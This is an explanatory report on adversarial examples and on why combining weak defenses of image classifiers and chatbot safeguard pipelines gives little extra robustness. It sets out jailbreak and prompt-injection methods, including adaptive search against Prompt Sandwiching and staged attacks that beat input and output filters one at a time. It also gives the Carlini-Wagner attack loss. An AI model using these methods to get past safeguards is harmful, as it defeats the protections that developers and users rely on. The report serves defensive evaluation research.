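# Why combining weak adversarial defenses does not yield a strong one

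## Adversarial examples, defenses and the attacker who knows the defense

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers have made them for image classifiers, speech recognizers, malware detectors and chatbots. They have also proposed many defenses, many of which stopped only the attacks their designers had in mind. A natural response is to combine several imperfect defenses, so that an attack that gets past one still faces another. Developers of large language models now protect their products this way. How much protection this adds depends heavily on who is attacking and what they know.

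### Fooling an image classifier and a chatbot

The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies images, labeled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his colleagues then changed the pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, moving each value in the direction that increased the network's error. GoogLeNet labeled the altered photograph a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, though the two photographs look the same to a person. Both confidence figures come from a caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists.

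Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as the sum of many small changes. A network multiplies its input values by weights and adds the results. Suppose there are *n* values, the weights have average size *m*, and the attacker shifts every value by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the sum. The sum then grows by ε*mn*. Each change is invisible, but their total effect grows with the number of values, and a photograph has a great many. The attacker finds the right directions by computing the gradient, as engineers do to train the network, but with respect to the pixels instead of the weights.

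Distortion is the size of the alteration. The usual measure is the L2 norm: scale every pixel value to lie between 0 and 1, take the difference between the altered image *x*\* and the original *x* at each value, and compute

$$d(x^*,x)=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i^*-x_i)^2}.$$

A color image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set in this research, has 32 by 32 pixels and 3,072 values. Changing every value by 1/255 gives a distortion of about 0.22, which nobody would notice. Changing a single value by about a fifth of its range gives the same distortion. Figures from different test sets can't be compared directly, because attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, tend to need more distortion than attacks on natural photographs. Some early papers also average over the pixels before taking the square root, which makes their numbers much smaller.

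The other measure is attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the result he wants. For images, it needs to be read alongside distortion. A 100% success rate at a distortion of 0.2 means the defense has failed badly, but the same rate at a distortion of 20 means almost nothing, because the attacker has more or less replaced the image with a different one.

The corresponding attack on language models is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In its survey of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a chatbot that refused a request containing a forbidden word but complied when the user drew the word in ASCII art, a picture made of typed characters. NIST puts the distance in meaning between the two requests at exactly zero, although they have little in common as strings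 of characters. Text therefore has no good equivalent of pixel distortion, and researchers mostly report success rates alone.

Those rates depend on conventions that differ between papers. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) let one of their attacks try each harmful request 40 times and counted a success if any try worked. However, they counted only answers that an automated grader scored as maximally harmful. More tries or a more lenient grader would have produced higher success rates against the same defense.

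### Answering correctly, or refusing to answer

A defense can try to make the model answer correctly in spite of the alteration, for instance by smoothing an image before the classifier receives it, or by including adversarial examples in the training data. Alternatively it can rely on a detector, a component that flags suspicious inputs or outputs so that the system can reject them. (For a chatbot facing a harmful request the two aims nearly coincide, since a refusal is the correct answer.)

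Neither aim means much without a limit on false alarms, the harmless inputs that a defense rejects, because a detector could stop every attack by rejecting everything. Real detectors produce a score and compare it with a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more harmless inputs. Suppose a service receives a million harmless questions and a hundred harmful ones a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would refuse 10,000 harmless questions to catch at most a hundred harmful ones. McKenzie and colleagues set the detectors in their experiments to reject 15% of harmless requests, a rate they called impractically high for most applications. They used the same rate for every pipeline to compare the detectors fairly, and a rate that high favors the defender.

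Defenses that aim for correct answers are also limited by their effect on ordinary inputs. Heavy smoothing removes details that the classifier needs, and NIST lists reduced accuracy on these inputs among the known drawbacks of training on adversarial examples. A chatbot trained hard against jailbreaks may also start to refuse harmless questions.

Detectors are most limited when attacks look ordinary. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that many of the texts that got past commercial and open-source detectors showed no obvious harmful intent, so a detector could not flag them without raising significantly more false alarms.

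### Four ways to combine defenses

A combined defense runs several defenses, called layers, under one decision rule. The rule determines what an attacker must achieve, so it deserves as much attention as the layers.

**Reject if any detector fires.** He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, built a system of this kind from three detectors that other teams had designed separately. Each detector *D<sub>j</sub>* gives a score that is positive when the input looks adversarial, and the system uses only the highest:

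$$D(x)=\max_j D_j(x).$$

The attacker needs a single input that the classifier gets wrong and that keeps every detector's score below zero. Finding one may well be hard by trial and error, but an attacker who knows all three detectors can treat them as a single detector whose score is the maximum of the three, and search for an input that lowers that score below zero. False alarms also accumulate, so three detectors that each reject 1% of harmless inputs can together reject up to 3%.

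In a majority vote, several classifiers label the input and the most common label wins. An attacker who wants any wrong answer has to mislead only enough classifiers to outvote the rest. In the "specialists+1" defense of Abbasi and Gagné, which He and colleagues also studied, a generalist classifier handles all categories while specialists each handle a subset. If the generalist and all the specialists that can name a category agree on it, the system accepts that answer. Otherwise, all the classifiers vote, and the system can treat a narrow result as a sign of tampering. The attacker's safest course is therefore to make every classifier that can name the target category do so.

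Xu, Evans and Qi proposed feature squeezing, a defense that checks whether a classifier gives similar answers for three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer color levels, and a copy in which a filter has replaced each pixel with the median of its neighborhood. The classifier produces a list of probabilities for each version, and the system rejects the image if any two lists differ by more than a threshold. An adversarial alteration is expected to rarely survive intact in both copies, so the lists should differ. To evade the defense, the attacker must get the same wrong answer from all three versions, with probabilities that agree to within the threshold.

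Chatbot defenses are usually layered in sequence, in a safeguard pipeline made up of the language model and the classifiers and filters that check its inputs and outputs. In the version McKenzie and colleagues formalized, an input classifier scores the user's request, an output classifier scores the model's answer, and the user receives the answer only if both scores fall below their thresholds. An attacker has to get a request past the input classifier, get the model to comply, and get the answer past the output classifier. The answer must also still serve the attacker's purpose, which rules out many disguises.

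The pipeline follows the same logic as the any-detector rule, with the model's own refusals as one more detector. In practice, though, its layers check different texts. The attacker writes the request but can influence what the output classifier sees only through the model's response, which is a real obstacle. However, a pipeline may reveal which layer blocked a request, and this would let the attacker work on one layer at a time.

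### Static and adaptive attackers

A static attacker runs a standard algorithm or tries jailbreaks from a public list, without tailoring the attack to the defense. An adaptive attacker knows the defense, or can probe it, and optimizes the attack against it. In this report, a weak defense is one that stops static attackers but fails against adaptive ones.

An attacker's knowledge of the defense is separate from their access to the model. An attacker with full, or white-box, access has the network's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients. One with query, or black-box, access can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may or may not include confidence scores. He et al. give both their static and adaptive attackers full access, so the static attacker lacks only the knowledge that a defense is present.

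An attacker who can only query a model is at less of a disadvantage than it sounds. NIST reports that recent methods typically evade image classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also use transfer, the tendency of an attack made against one model or defense to work on another. He builds a substitute model, attacks it with full access, and sends the result to the real target. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial example", reported this tendency. In its experiments, handwritten digits altered to fool one network were also misread by others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks. Transfer matters for combined defenses because an input that fools one defense may fool the next without further work.

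Computer security has long assumed that the attacker knows the defense. Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs, who wrote on military ciphers in 1883, for the principle that a system should remain secure even when the adversary knows its design. The assumption is pessimistic for a commercial chatbot with secret filters, and a result obtained with full access does not automatically carry over to one. But anyone with an account can probe a filter, and its secrecy lasts only until somebody works out how it behaves.

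The gap between the two attackers can be large. Nasr and colleagues tested Prompt Sandwiching, a defense against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a document or message that the model handles for its user. The defense repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of it. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools, had success rates as low as 1% against it. Nasr and colleagues then ran a search in which a language model proposed variations on candidate attacks, using feedback from the target to guide each new round. The success rate rose above 95%. One successful injection presented the malicious action as a necessary step in the user's own task, so repeating the task did not protect against it.

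The pattern also occurs outside language models. Defensive distillation, a training method for image classifiers, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. That measurement was correct, but it covered only attacks that already existed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then introduced new attacks that succeeded every time.

### The hope behind stacking

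Engineers call the layering of imperfect protections "defense in depth". A familiar picture is a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. McKenzie and colleagues credit the phrase to McGuiness (2001) and the image to the psychologist James Reason (1990), who studied how accidents happen in complex systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review for policymakers chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes AI developers as adopting defense in depth to limit the impact of individual safeguard failures.

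The case for combining defenses is that no single layer has to be good if the layers fail on different attacks. Suppose each of three layers misses a tenth of all attacks. If no two layers missed the same attack, any two of them would be enough to stop every attack. Complete separation is unrealistic, but if the misses overlap only by chance, the three layers together let through one attack in a thousand. Designers can aim for layers that fail in different places. Feature squeezing pairs two filters because reducing the color levels removes small changes to many pixels, while the median filter removes large changes to a few. An output classifier checks the answer regardless of how the user disguised the question. And if a system rejects whenever any detector fires, adding a detector can never let through more attacks from a fixed list.

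The argument assumes that each layer misses "a tenth of all attacks", but a miss rate describes only the collection of attacks assembled before the test. An adaptive attacker does not draw at random from that collection. He searches for an input that gets past every layer at once, and he needs only one. The layers' separate miss rates do not show whether such inputs exist, or how much more distortion or how many more attempts it takes to find them.

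He and colleagues therefore asked in 2017 whether a combined defense is significantly stronger than its individual parts against someone who attacks the combination. For the three image defenses they tested, they concluded that it is not. A combination should be compared with its strongest part, because a defender could deploy that part alone and spare users the false alarms of the others. Whether an improvement is significant also depends on its practical effect. Doubling the distortion an attacker needs gains the defender very little if the altered image still looks untouched, but turning an afternoon's work on a jailbreak into a month's may stop most of the people who would have tried.

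## What theory says about combining defenses

### How often two layers miss the same attack

A second layer earns its false alarms only if it stops attacks that the first one misses. Suppose layers A and B check the same input, and that over some collection of attacks A misses a share *p*<sub>1</sub> and B a share *p*<sub>2</sub>. The share that gets past both is

$$p_1p_2+\phi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

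The coefficient φ (phi) is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is zero if the misses overlap only by chance and positive if they overlap more than that. A designer who multiplies the two miss rates assumes that φ is zero. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies the formula to the safeguards around language models, but it holds for any two yes-or-no events, so only the value of φ is open to dispute.

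If two layers, A and B, each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If their misses are correlated at φ = 0.5, the figure is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, more than five times as high. Layer B then misses 55% of the attacks that A misses, although it misses only 10% overall. Adding B still cuts the miss rate from 10% to 5.5%. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, correlation shrinks the gain from a second layer without removing it.

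Correlation raises the combined miss rate by a larger factor when the individual layers are good. If two layers each miss 1% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss one attack in 10,000. With a φ of only 0.1 between their misses, both miss about 11 in 10,000.

The coefficient is also easy to misread, because its range depends on the miss rates. It can reach 1 only if both layers miss equally often. If A misses 10% of attacks and B misses 1%, φ can't exceed about 0.30. That value might be moderate for another pair of layers, but for this pair it is the worst possible, because every attack that passes B also passes A, so A adds nothing. The minimum varies too, and two layers that each miss 10% of attacks but never miss the same one have a φ of only −0.11.

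The same arithmetic applies to harmless inputs. If three independent layers each reject 2% of them, a harmless input passes all three with probability 0.98³, or 94.1%, so the combination rejects 5.9%. Correlation lowers this total, which would stay at 2% if the three layers always rejected the same harmless inputs. The defender therefore wants layers that reject the same harmless inputs but miss different attacks. This is hard to achieve, because layers that look for similar features will probably miss the same attacks too.

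To keep the total share of harmless inputs rejected at 2%, the defender would have to loosen each of the three independent layers until it rejected about 0.67%, and each would then miss more attacks. A fair test compares this loosened stack with the best single layer set to reject 2%. A stack that rejects 5.9% ought to stop more attacks than a single layer that rejects 2%, but part of the improvement comes from being stricter, which the defender could have achieved by adjusting one layer's threshold.

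### Why separately built layers fail together

Software engineers encountered correlated failure decades before large language models. In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes a vote. This works if the teams make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that condition with 27 versions of one program, written by students at two universities and each run on a million test inputs. Most versions were very reliable individually, but several failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

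The programmers had not copied from one another, so why did their errors coincide? Eckhardt and Lee had given an explanation a year earlier: some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input *x*. Two teams that work separately both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

$$E[\theta^2]=(E[\theta])^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

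The first term on the right is the answer that multiplication gives. The variance is added to it and is zero only if every input is equally hard. The teams are independent in this model, but they find the same inputs hard.

The same model describes layers that different people have built from similar materials. Suppose a typical layer misses 55% of the hardest tenth of attacks and 5% of the rest, for an overall miss rate of 10%. Two such layers together miss 3.25% of attacks, more than three times the 1% expected if their misses were independent, and φ is 0.25. This can happen even if the layers share no code, training data or designers.

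Using different methods can, in principle, avoid this problem. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods, so that an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. This replaces the variance with a covariance between two difficulty functions, which can be small or even negative. If it is negative, the pair does better than it would if its failures were independent. Designers of layered defenses hope for this when they combine, for example, a filter that measures how natural a prompt looks with a classifier that judges its meaning. Two classifiers of the same kind are much less likely to achieve it, even if different teams build them.

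A difference in design is only weak evidence that two methods find different inputs hard, so this has to be measured. Alotaibi and Ahmed give a reason to expect overlap in chatbots. The safeguards they consider all surround the same language model, whose safety behavior is concentrated in the first few words of its answer. An input that disrupts that behavior may also mislead a filter, a probe or a voting scheme that relies on the same model. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat this as a hypothesis, and they could not distinguish it in their measurements from the simpler possibility that some harmful requests are easier to get answered.

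Littlewood and Strigini (2004) extended the analysis from software reliability to security, where attackers search for the hard inputs rather than leaving them to chance. As Alotaibi and Ahmed summarize it, the adversary becomes the common cause of failure. An attacker who finds a property that several layers share can defeat them all with the effort needed to defeat one.

### One input is enough

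All the quantities so far are averages over a collection of attacks, which are appropriate for measuring defense against a static attacker. An adaptive attacker needs only one input that passes every layer, so defense against an adaptive attacker should be measured by how much work it takes to find that input.

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker can draw fresh attempts from the test collection, each with the same independent chance of success. If 1% of attempts get past a pair of layers, the probability that at least one of 40 attempts succeeds is 33%. If 5.5% get past, it is 90%. An attacker who learns from failures should need fewer attempts than one who draws at random.

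For the same reason, a clean test result is less reassuring than it looks. If a tester runs 1,000 attacks and none gets past both layers, the true joint miss rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the 95% confidence bound. At that rate, an attacker would need about 330 random attempts, on average, to succeed. The bound applies only to attacks like those in the test.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a lower bound on the expected loss per use of a guarded system. Let α be the share of uses that come from an adversary, σ the probability that the adversary gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the least harm such an output does. The expected loss per use is then at least ασλ, however small the guard's average error on ordinary traffic. For example, if one use in 10,000 is hostile and half of those succeed, there are 50 successful attacks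 per million uses. Measuring σ requires attacking the system.

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three measurements of a layered defense that are easy to confuse. A tester can attack each layer separately, with prompts tailored to it, and record which harmful requests get through. He can also give both layers the same prompts and count the joint misses, which the formula for φ requires, or he can attack the assembled system. They show that results from the separate attacks don't determine the number of joint misses. Making a prompt look natural to a filter doesn't help it get past a classifier that judges meaning, so each layer may miss the attack tailored to it and still stop the attack that beat the other. Neither the separate results nor the joint misses predict what an attacker achieves against the whole system. In a real pipeline the layers often run in sequence, and a layer that rewrites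 or adds to the prompt changes what the next layer receives.

An adaptive attack on a combined defense can be easier or harder than its components' individual miss rates suggest. Two idealized cases show how wide the range is.

### Extra distortion: a geometric illustration

In this illustration, which describes no real defense, an image is a point and an alteration is an arrow that starts there. Each layer has its own direction and lets an altered image through only if the arrow extends at least a distance *m* in that direction. An attacker who faces one layer moves the image straight along that layer's direction, with a distortion of *m*.

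With two such layers, let *c* be the cosine of the angle between their directions. The shortest arrow that satisfies both runs midway between them, and its length is

$$m\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c}}.$$

| Cosine between the two directions | Distortion needed to pass both layers |
|---|---|
| 1 (same direction) | 1.00 *m* |
| 0.5 | 1.15 *m* |
| 0 (right angle) | 1.41 *m* |
| −0.5 | 2.00 *m* |
| −0.9 | 4.47 *m* |
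| −1 (exactly opposed) | impossible |

If the directions coincide, the attacker can get past the second layer without making a larger change to the image. If they are unrelated, the change must be 41% larger. (In a space with 3,072 dimensions, like that of the small CIFAR-10 images, two randomly chosen directions are almost exactly at right angles.) The two layers block the attacker completely only if the directions are exactly opposed, so that every step toward getting past one layer is a step away from getting past the other.

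An extra 41% distortion makes little practical difference. It would raise an invisible CIFAR-10 distortion from 0.22 to 0.31, or from 1/255 to about 1.4/255 per value, which would still be invisible.

Adding layers increases the distortion an attacker needs, but only slowly. If the layers' directions are at right angles to one another, defeating *k* layers takes √*k* times the distortion of defeating one, so a tenfold increase requires 100 layers. If each of the 100 independently rejected 2% of harmless images, together they would reject 87%. Extra layers help even less when their directions are slightly alike. If every pair has the same cosine *c*, the required distortion is *m*√(*k*/(1+(*k*−1)*c*)), where *m* is the distortion needed for one layer. For a positive *c*, this never exceeds *m*/√*c*, however many layers the defender adds. At a cosine of 0.25, ten layers require 1.75 times as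 much distortion as one, and a thousand require just under twice as much.

Combining two layers of unequal strength gains even less over the stronger layer alone, which is the right baseline. Suppose the shortest perturbation that evades the stronger layer has length *m*, and the shortest that evades the weaker one has length 0.3*m*. If these two perturbations are at right angles, evading both layers takes a perturbation about 4% longer than *m*. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3 or more, the weaker layer adds nothing, because the shortest perturbation that evades the stronger layer also evades the weaker one.

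Real layers have curved boundaries, pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and the attacker must also make the classifier give a wrong answer. Any of these could make a combination harder to beat than the flat-boundary picture suggests, or leave no solution within the allowed distortion. The picture still explains why we shouldn't expect a large improvement by default. That would require layers for which evading one makes another harder to evade, and building them separately does nothing to ensure this.

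### Extra search: when costs multiply and when they add

The effort a jailbreak takes is mostly the number of attempts. Suppose one candidate prompt in 1,000 passes layer A, one in 1,000 passes layer B, and the two events are independent. An attacker who submits random candidates and learns only whether the prompt passed every layer needs about 1,000,000 attempts on average. A third independent layer with the same pass rate would raise this to a billion. If attackers had to search this way, a handful of mediocre layers would make an excellent defense.

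An attacker who can solve the layers separately tries about 1,000 candidates until one passes A, keeps the part of the prompt that got it past A, and tries about 1,000 variations of the rest until one passes B. That takes about 2,000 tries in total, and a third layer adds about 1,000 more. Similarly, a three-digit lock that opens only on the full combination has 1,000 settings to try, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, opening it takes at most 30 tries.

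An attacker can save effort by beating two layers separately and then combining the solutions, but only under certain conditions. The attacker must know which layer blocked an attempt, or have a copy or close approximation of a layer to attack in private. Both solutions must fit into one input and still work when combined. For example, disguising the request might get it past the input filter, while an instruction about the answer's format gets the answer past the output filter. The answer must also still be useful, since a request garbled enough to pass every filter may get a useless one.

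These conditions can hold partially. Suppose that each time the attacker varies his prompt to work on B, it continues to pass A with probability *r*. His second stage then takes about 1,000/*r* attempts. At *r* = 1, he is back to a total of 2,000. If half of his variations spoil the first solution, the total is 3,000, and if nine out of ten do, it is 11,000. The total returns to about a million only when *r* falls to one in 1,000, where his success against A no longer helps him. So the attacker avoids most of the attempts even when his solutions to A and B fit together badly. Staged attacks on language-model pipelines exploit this.

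This case is more hopeful for a defender than the geometric one. Extra layers can multiply the attacker's work many times over if the attacker can't defeat them one at a time. Hiding which layer blocked an input, or choosing layers so that getting past one makes it harder to get past another, may add more protection than another filter of the same kind.

### Detecting attacks is about as hard as classifying them

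In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved a limit on detectors that also applies to combinations of them. The theorem covers any classifier that can reject inputs, regardless of how many parts it has. This includes a classifier with three detectors that rejects an input if any of them flags it, because the whole system acts as a single classifier that can reject.

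A detector is robust on an image, up to distance ε, if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Tramèr showed how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects and stays correct up to distance ε/2.

Suppose an attacker has moved the image *x* by at most ε/2, to *x̂*. The defender runs the detector on *x̂*. If the detector gives a label, the label is right, because *x̂* is within ε of *x*. If it rejects *x̂*, the defender searches everything within ε/2 of *x̂* for an input that the detector accepts, and uses the label it gives there. Such an input always exists, because the detector accepts the original *x*, which is within ε/2 of *x̂*. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from *x*, so its label is also right. By the same reasoning, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors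 can correct half as many.

The search is far too slow for a neural network, so the classifier is impractical, but the construction is useful for checking claims about detectors. Robust classification is well studied, and progress has been slow. Tramèr argues that the bottleneck seems to be training data more than computing power, and his construction needs no more training data than the detector did. A detector that looks too good to be true therefore implies an equally suspect classifier, and people know much more about what is plausible for classifiers.

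Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than the best then available. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% against alterations with an L2 distortion of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy up to 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Feature squeezing was also among the 12, and its reported results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, implied 67% accuracy where the best classifier reached 54%. The figures were inflated mainly because most of the designers had tested against fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered all attacks.

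Tramèr notes that this does not prove the 12 claims false, because the detectors' designers might have made a breakthrough without noticing. But the theorem does rule out the possibility that a stack of detectors is very robust while robust classification, even by slow classifiers, remains far off. There is little sign that extra computation makes classifiers more robust. The theorem still allows detectors to withstand perturbations twice as large as classifiers can. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust to ε/2 yields a slow detector robust to ε. Results for defenses with mathematical guarantees fit this factor of two well. The best certified classifier he cites had 39% guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could move by 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

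Under the theorem, an image counts as lost if any bad alteration exists within the distance, however long it would take to find. A combination whose weak points take a great deal of computation to find would score badly by this definition but might still be a good defense. The proof also requires a true distance measure, one for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measure for adversarial patches, which counts the pixels in a contiguous block, does not meet this requirement. The theorem also fits chatbots poorly, because refusing a harmful request is already the correct answer and there is no hidden correct label to recover.

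### When weak parts do add up

Boosting, a famous technique in machine learning, combines many classifiers that are each only slightly better than guessing into one that is very accurate. In *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result for robustness, which seems at first to contradict the claim that weak defenses don't combine into a strong one.

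They start with a training method that makes few errors on ordinary inputs but produces classifiers that are robust on only a small share β of them. The method works in rounds:

1. Train a classifier, and find the training examples on which it is not robust.
2. Train a second classifier on only those examples. It will be robust on a share β of what was left. Repeat with whatever remains.
3. At the end, line the classifiers up in order. Each one answers only if it gives the same label to every original that the attacker could have turned into the present input, and otherwise passes the input along.

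After *T* rounds, the share of inputs on which no classifier is robust is at most (1−β)<sup>*T*</sup>. If each classifier is robust on 10% of its inputs and the designer wants 90% robustness overall, the theorem requires about 30 rounds, each with an ordinary error rate of at most 0.5%.

Here the layers' failure rates multiply, as optimists hope, for three reasons. Each classifier is robust on its share of inputs against every allowed alteration, so an adaptive attacker gains nothing there by knowing the design. The designer trains each new classifier on the failures of the earlier ones, so they don't all fail on the same inputs. And each classifier abstains when it can't guarantee its answer. The weak defenses that people usually stack have none of these properties. An adaptive attacker beats such a defense on almost every input, so its β is close to zero, and the number of rounds grows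 in proportion to 1/β. At a β of 0.1%, the same target would take about 3,000 rounds, each with an ordinary error rate below 0.005%.

If β is at most one half, the classifiers must also be robust to a larger set of alterations than the final system will withstand. For the final system to withstand alterations up to a distance γ, the classifiers must withstand them up to 2γ. Two originals up to 2γ apart can be altered into the same input, so a classifier's label for that input can be guaranteed only if it gives both originals the same label. (Tramèr's factor of two also comes from adding two distances.) If β is above one half, ordinary boosting suffices without the larger set.

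Blum and colleagues proved the condition necessary with a simple example. It has infinitely many pairs of inputs, each with one input labeled plus and the other minus, and the attacker can move either input to a point midway between them. Only one input in each pair ever occurs in practice, and its label is the correct label for the midpoint. A learner that labels every midpoint by tossing a coin makes no errors on ordinary inputs and is robust on half of them, on average. No learner, including one that repeats the coin toss, can guarantee doing better than half, because learning the correct labels of some midpoints doesn't help it label the others.

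Boosting therefore guarantees that, for most inputs, no bypass exists within the allowed set of alterations, whatever the attacker's budget. The guarantee does not cover alterations outside that set. The theorem also assumes that a perfectly robust classifier exists and that the training method keeps reaching its share β on the increasingly hard examples that remain. Blum and colleagues leave open whether existing training methods can do that. Deciding when to stay silent is also difficult, because for a neural network it requires checking every input within γ, which practical methods can only approximate.

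### Does every set of guardrails have a bypass?

The most sweeping claim comes from NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, who argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (IEEE Security & Privacy, 2026) that Gödel's incompleteness theorem extends to AI guardrails. NIST described the paper in its announcement as a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts. If that were so, stacking guardrails could not make them universally robust, since a stack is still a finite set.

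The proof in the December 2025 preprint adapts a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Vassilev considers the set of all prompts that a policy blocks. He argues that this set is infinite because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by putting a harmless request in front of it, followed by an instruction to ignore that request. He then picks a number *n* and considers statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n*". Such a statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts. If a checker could prove one, a short program could search through all prompts and proofs, stop at the first proof of such a statement, and print the prompt *x*. For large *n*, that program is much shorter than *n*, which contradicts the statement the checker proved. So for any given checker, there are true statements it cannot prove.

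The argument up to this point is Chaitin's, and it is sound provided the checker never proves a falsehood. But Vassilev then concludes that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy", which does not follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that prints a certain prompt *x*, and a filter can reject a prompt without measuring how compressible it is. In fact, the proof took *x* from the set of prompts that the policy blocks.

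A guardrail that rejects everything is a counterexample to the claim as NIST words it. Nothing gets past this guardrail, although Vassilev's theorem about unprovable statements holds for it as well as for any other. A system that answered only prompts from an approved list of 100 would be equally safe and would have some use. The claim needs at least one further condition, that the guardrail must let ordinary requests through.

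Vassilev gives a second proof for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a fixed length. It has the same gap and a smaller flaw. To prove the theorem, Vassilev needs a *true* statement that the checker can't prove. In one of the proof's two cases the statement is false, but Vassilev still counts the checker's failure to prove it as success. The length limit also makes the number of prompts finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists, even if nobody could ever write it down.

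*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* gives a better argument for a similar conclusion, about outputs instead of prompts. It considers a perfect guard, which blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Amer and colleagues prove that if the model can produce any finite text, such a guard exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. Given a perfect guard, one such algorithm is to find a prompt that makes the model produce the text, then check whether the guard blocks it. But some policies have no such algorithm. For example, a policy might forbid any program that would ever perform a harmful action, and no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will do so, for the same reason that none can tell whether a program will ever stop.

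*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same result for guardrails that decide whether to run a program. It adds that no finite blacklist of individual programs can cover a dangerous kind of behavior, because infinitely many programs behave that way. This argument does not apply to a finite list of rules, since one rule can cover infinitely many cases.

These theorems apply directly to stacks, because several guards combined by a fixed decision rule form one guard. Adding layers therefore can't produce a perfect guard where none exists. For an undecidable policy, the defender has to accept either that some forbidden outputs will pass or that infinitely many permitted ones will not.

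A guard that makes infinitely many errors can still make them rarely in use. Amer and colleagues also prove that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as desired. It passes only the permitted texts in a large finite set that covers nearly all actual use. No general method exists for building this guard, but the impossibility theorem sets no minimum above zero for the average error. If the model's outputs have a maximum length, even a perfect guard exists in principle. However, Amer and colleagues cite work by Ball and others showing, under cryptographic assumptions, that a policy may have a perfect filter but no efficient one.

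These results don't address the attacker's costs, and neither does Vassilev's proof, which he says gives attackers no recipe for finding a bypass. His practical advice, however, aims to make finding an exploit cost more than attackers can spend. He recommends regular updates to the guardrails, preparation for quick recovery, and constant red-teaming, in which testers look for new attacks before real attackers do. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the theorem.

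The work of Amer and colleagues has a more specific consequence for choosing layers. No guard can always tell from a program's text whether running it will do harm. But a monitor that can observe and stop each action as the program attempts it can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions, because it only has to recognize them, without predicting them. This works if the designer can list the harmful actions and the monitor misses none of them. If the harm lies in text that a person will read, the monitor has to judge the text before delivering it, which brings back the original difficulty.

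## The 2017 experiments on combined image defenses

How much a combination gains depends on where its layers fail, so measuring the gain requires attacking the combination. In 2017, Warren He and four colleagues at UC Berkeley attacked three combined defenses of image classifiers. The designers of two of them had chosen parts meant to cover each other's weaknesses. The Berkeley team assembled the third from detectors that three other teams had built independently. The attacks beat all three combinations. It is less clear how much harder the combinations were to beat than their parts, because the answer depends on which results are compared.

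### One search for every defense

He and colleagues sampled 100 test images at random from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and dropped any that the classifier already got wrong. Their attacker knew the network's parameters and every detail of the defense. Given an image *x* with the correct label *y*, the attack looks for an altered image *x′* that makes this loss as small as possible:

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot J(F(x'),y).$$

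The first term is the square of the distortion. In the second, *F* is the classifier and *J* is a penalty that stays high until the classifier gives a wrong answer. The constant *c* sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distortion. If *c* is too small, the search barely changes the image and the label stays correct, while if it is too large, the search produces a wrong label but does nothing to limit the distortion.

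For an attacker who wants one specific wrong label *t*, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, give the penalty as

$$\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big).$$

*Z*(*x′*)<sub>*i*</sub> is the logit for label *i*, the network's raw score before conversion to a probability. The penalty falls as the target label's logit rises relative to the highest logit among the other labels, and it stops falling once the target leads by a margin of κ (kappa). When κ is zero, the wrong label needs only a slight lead. A larger κ produces a more confident wrong answer but requires more distortion.

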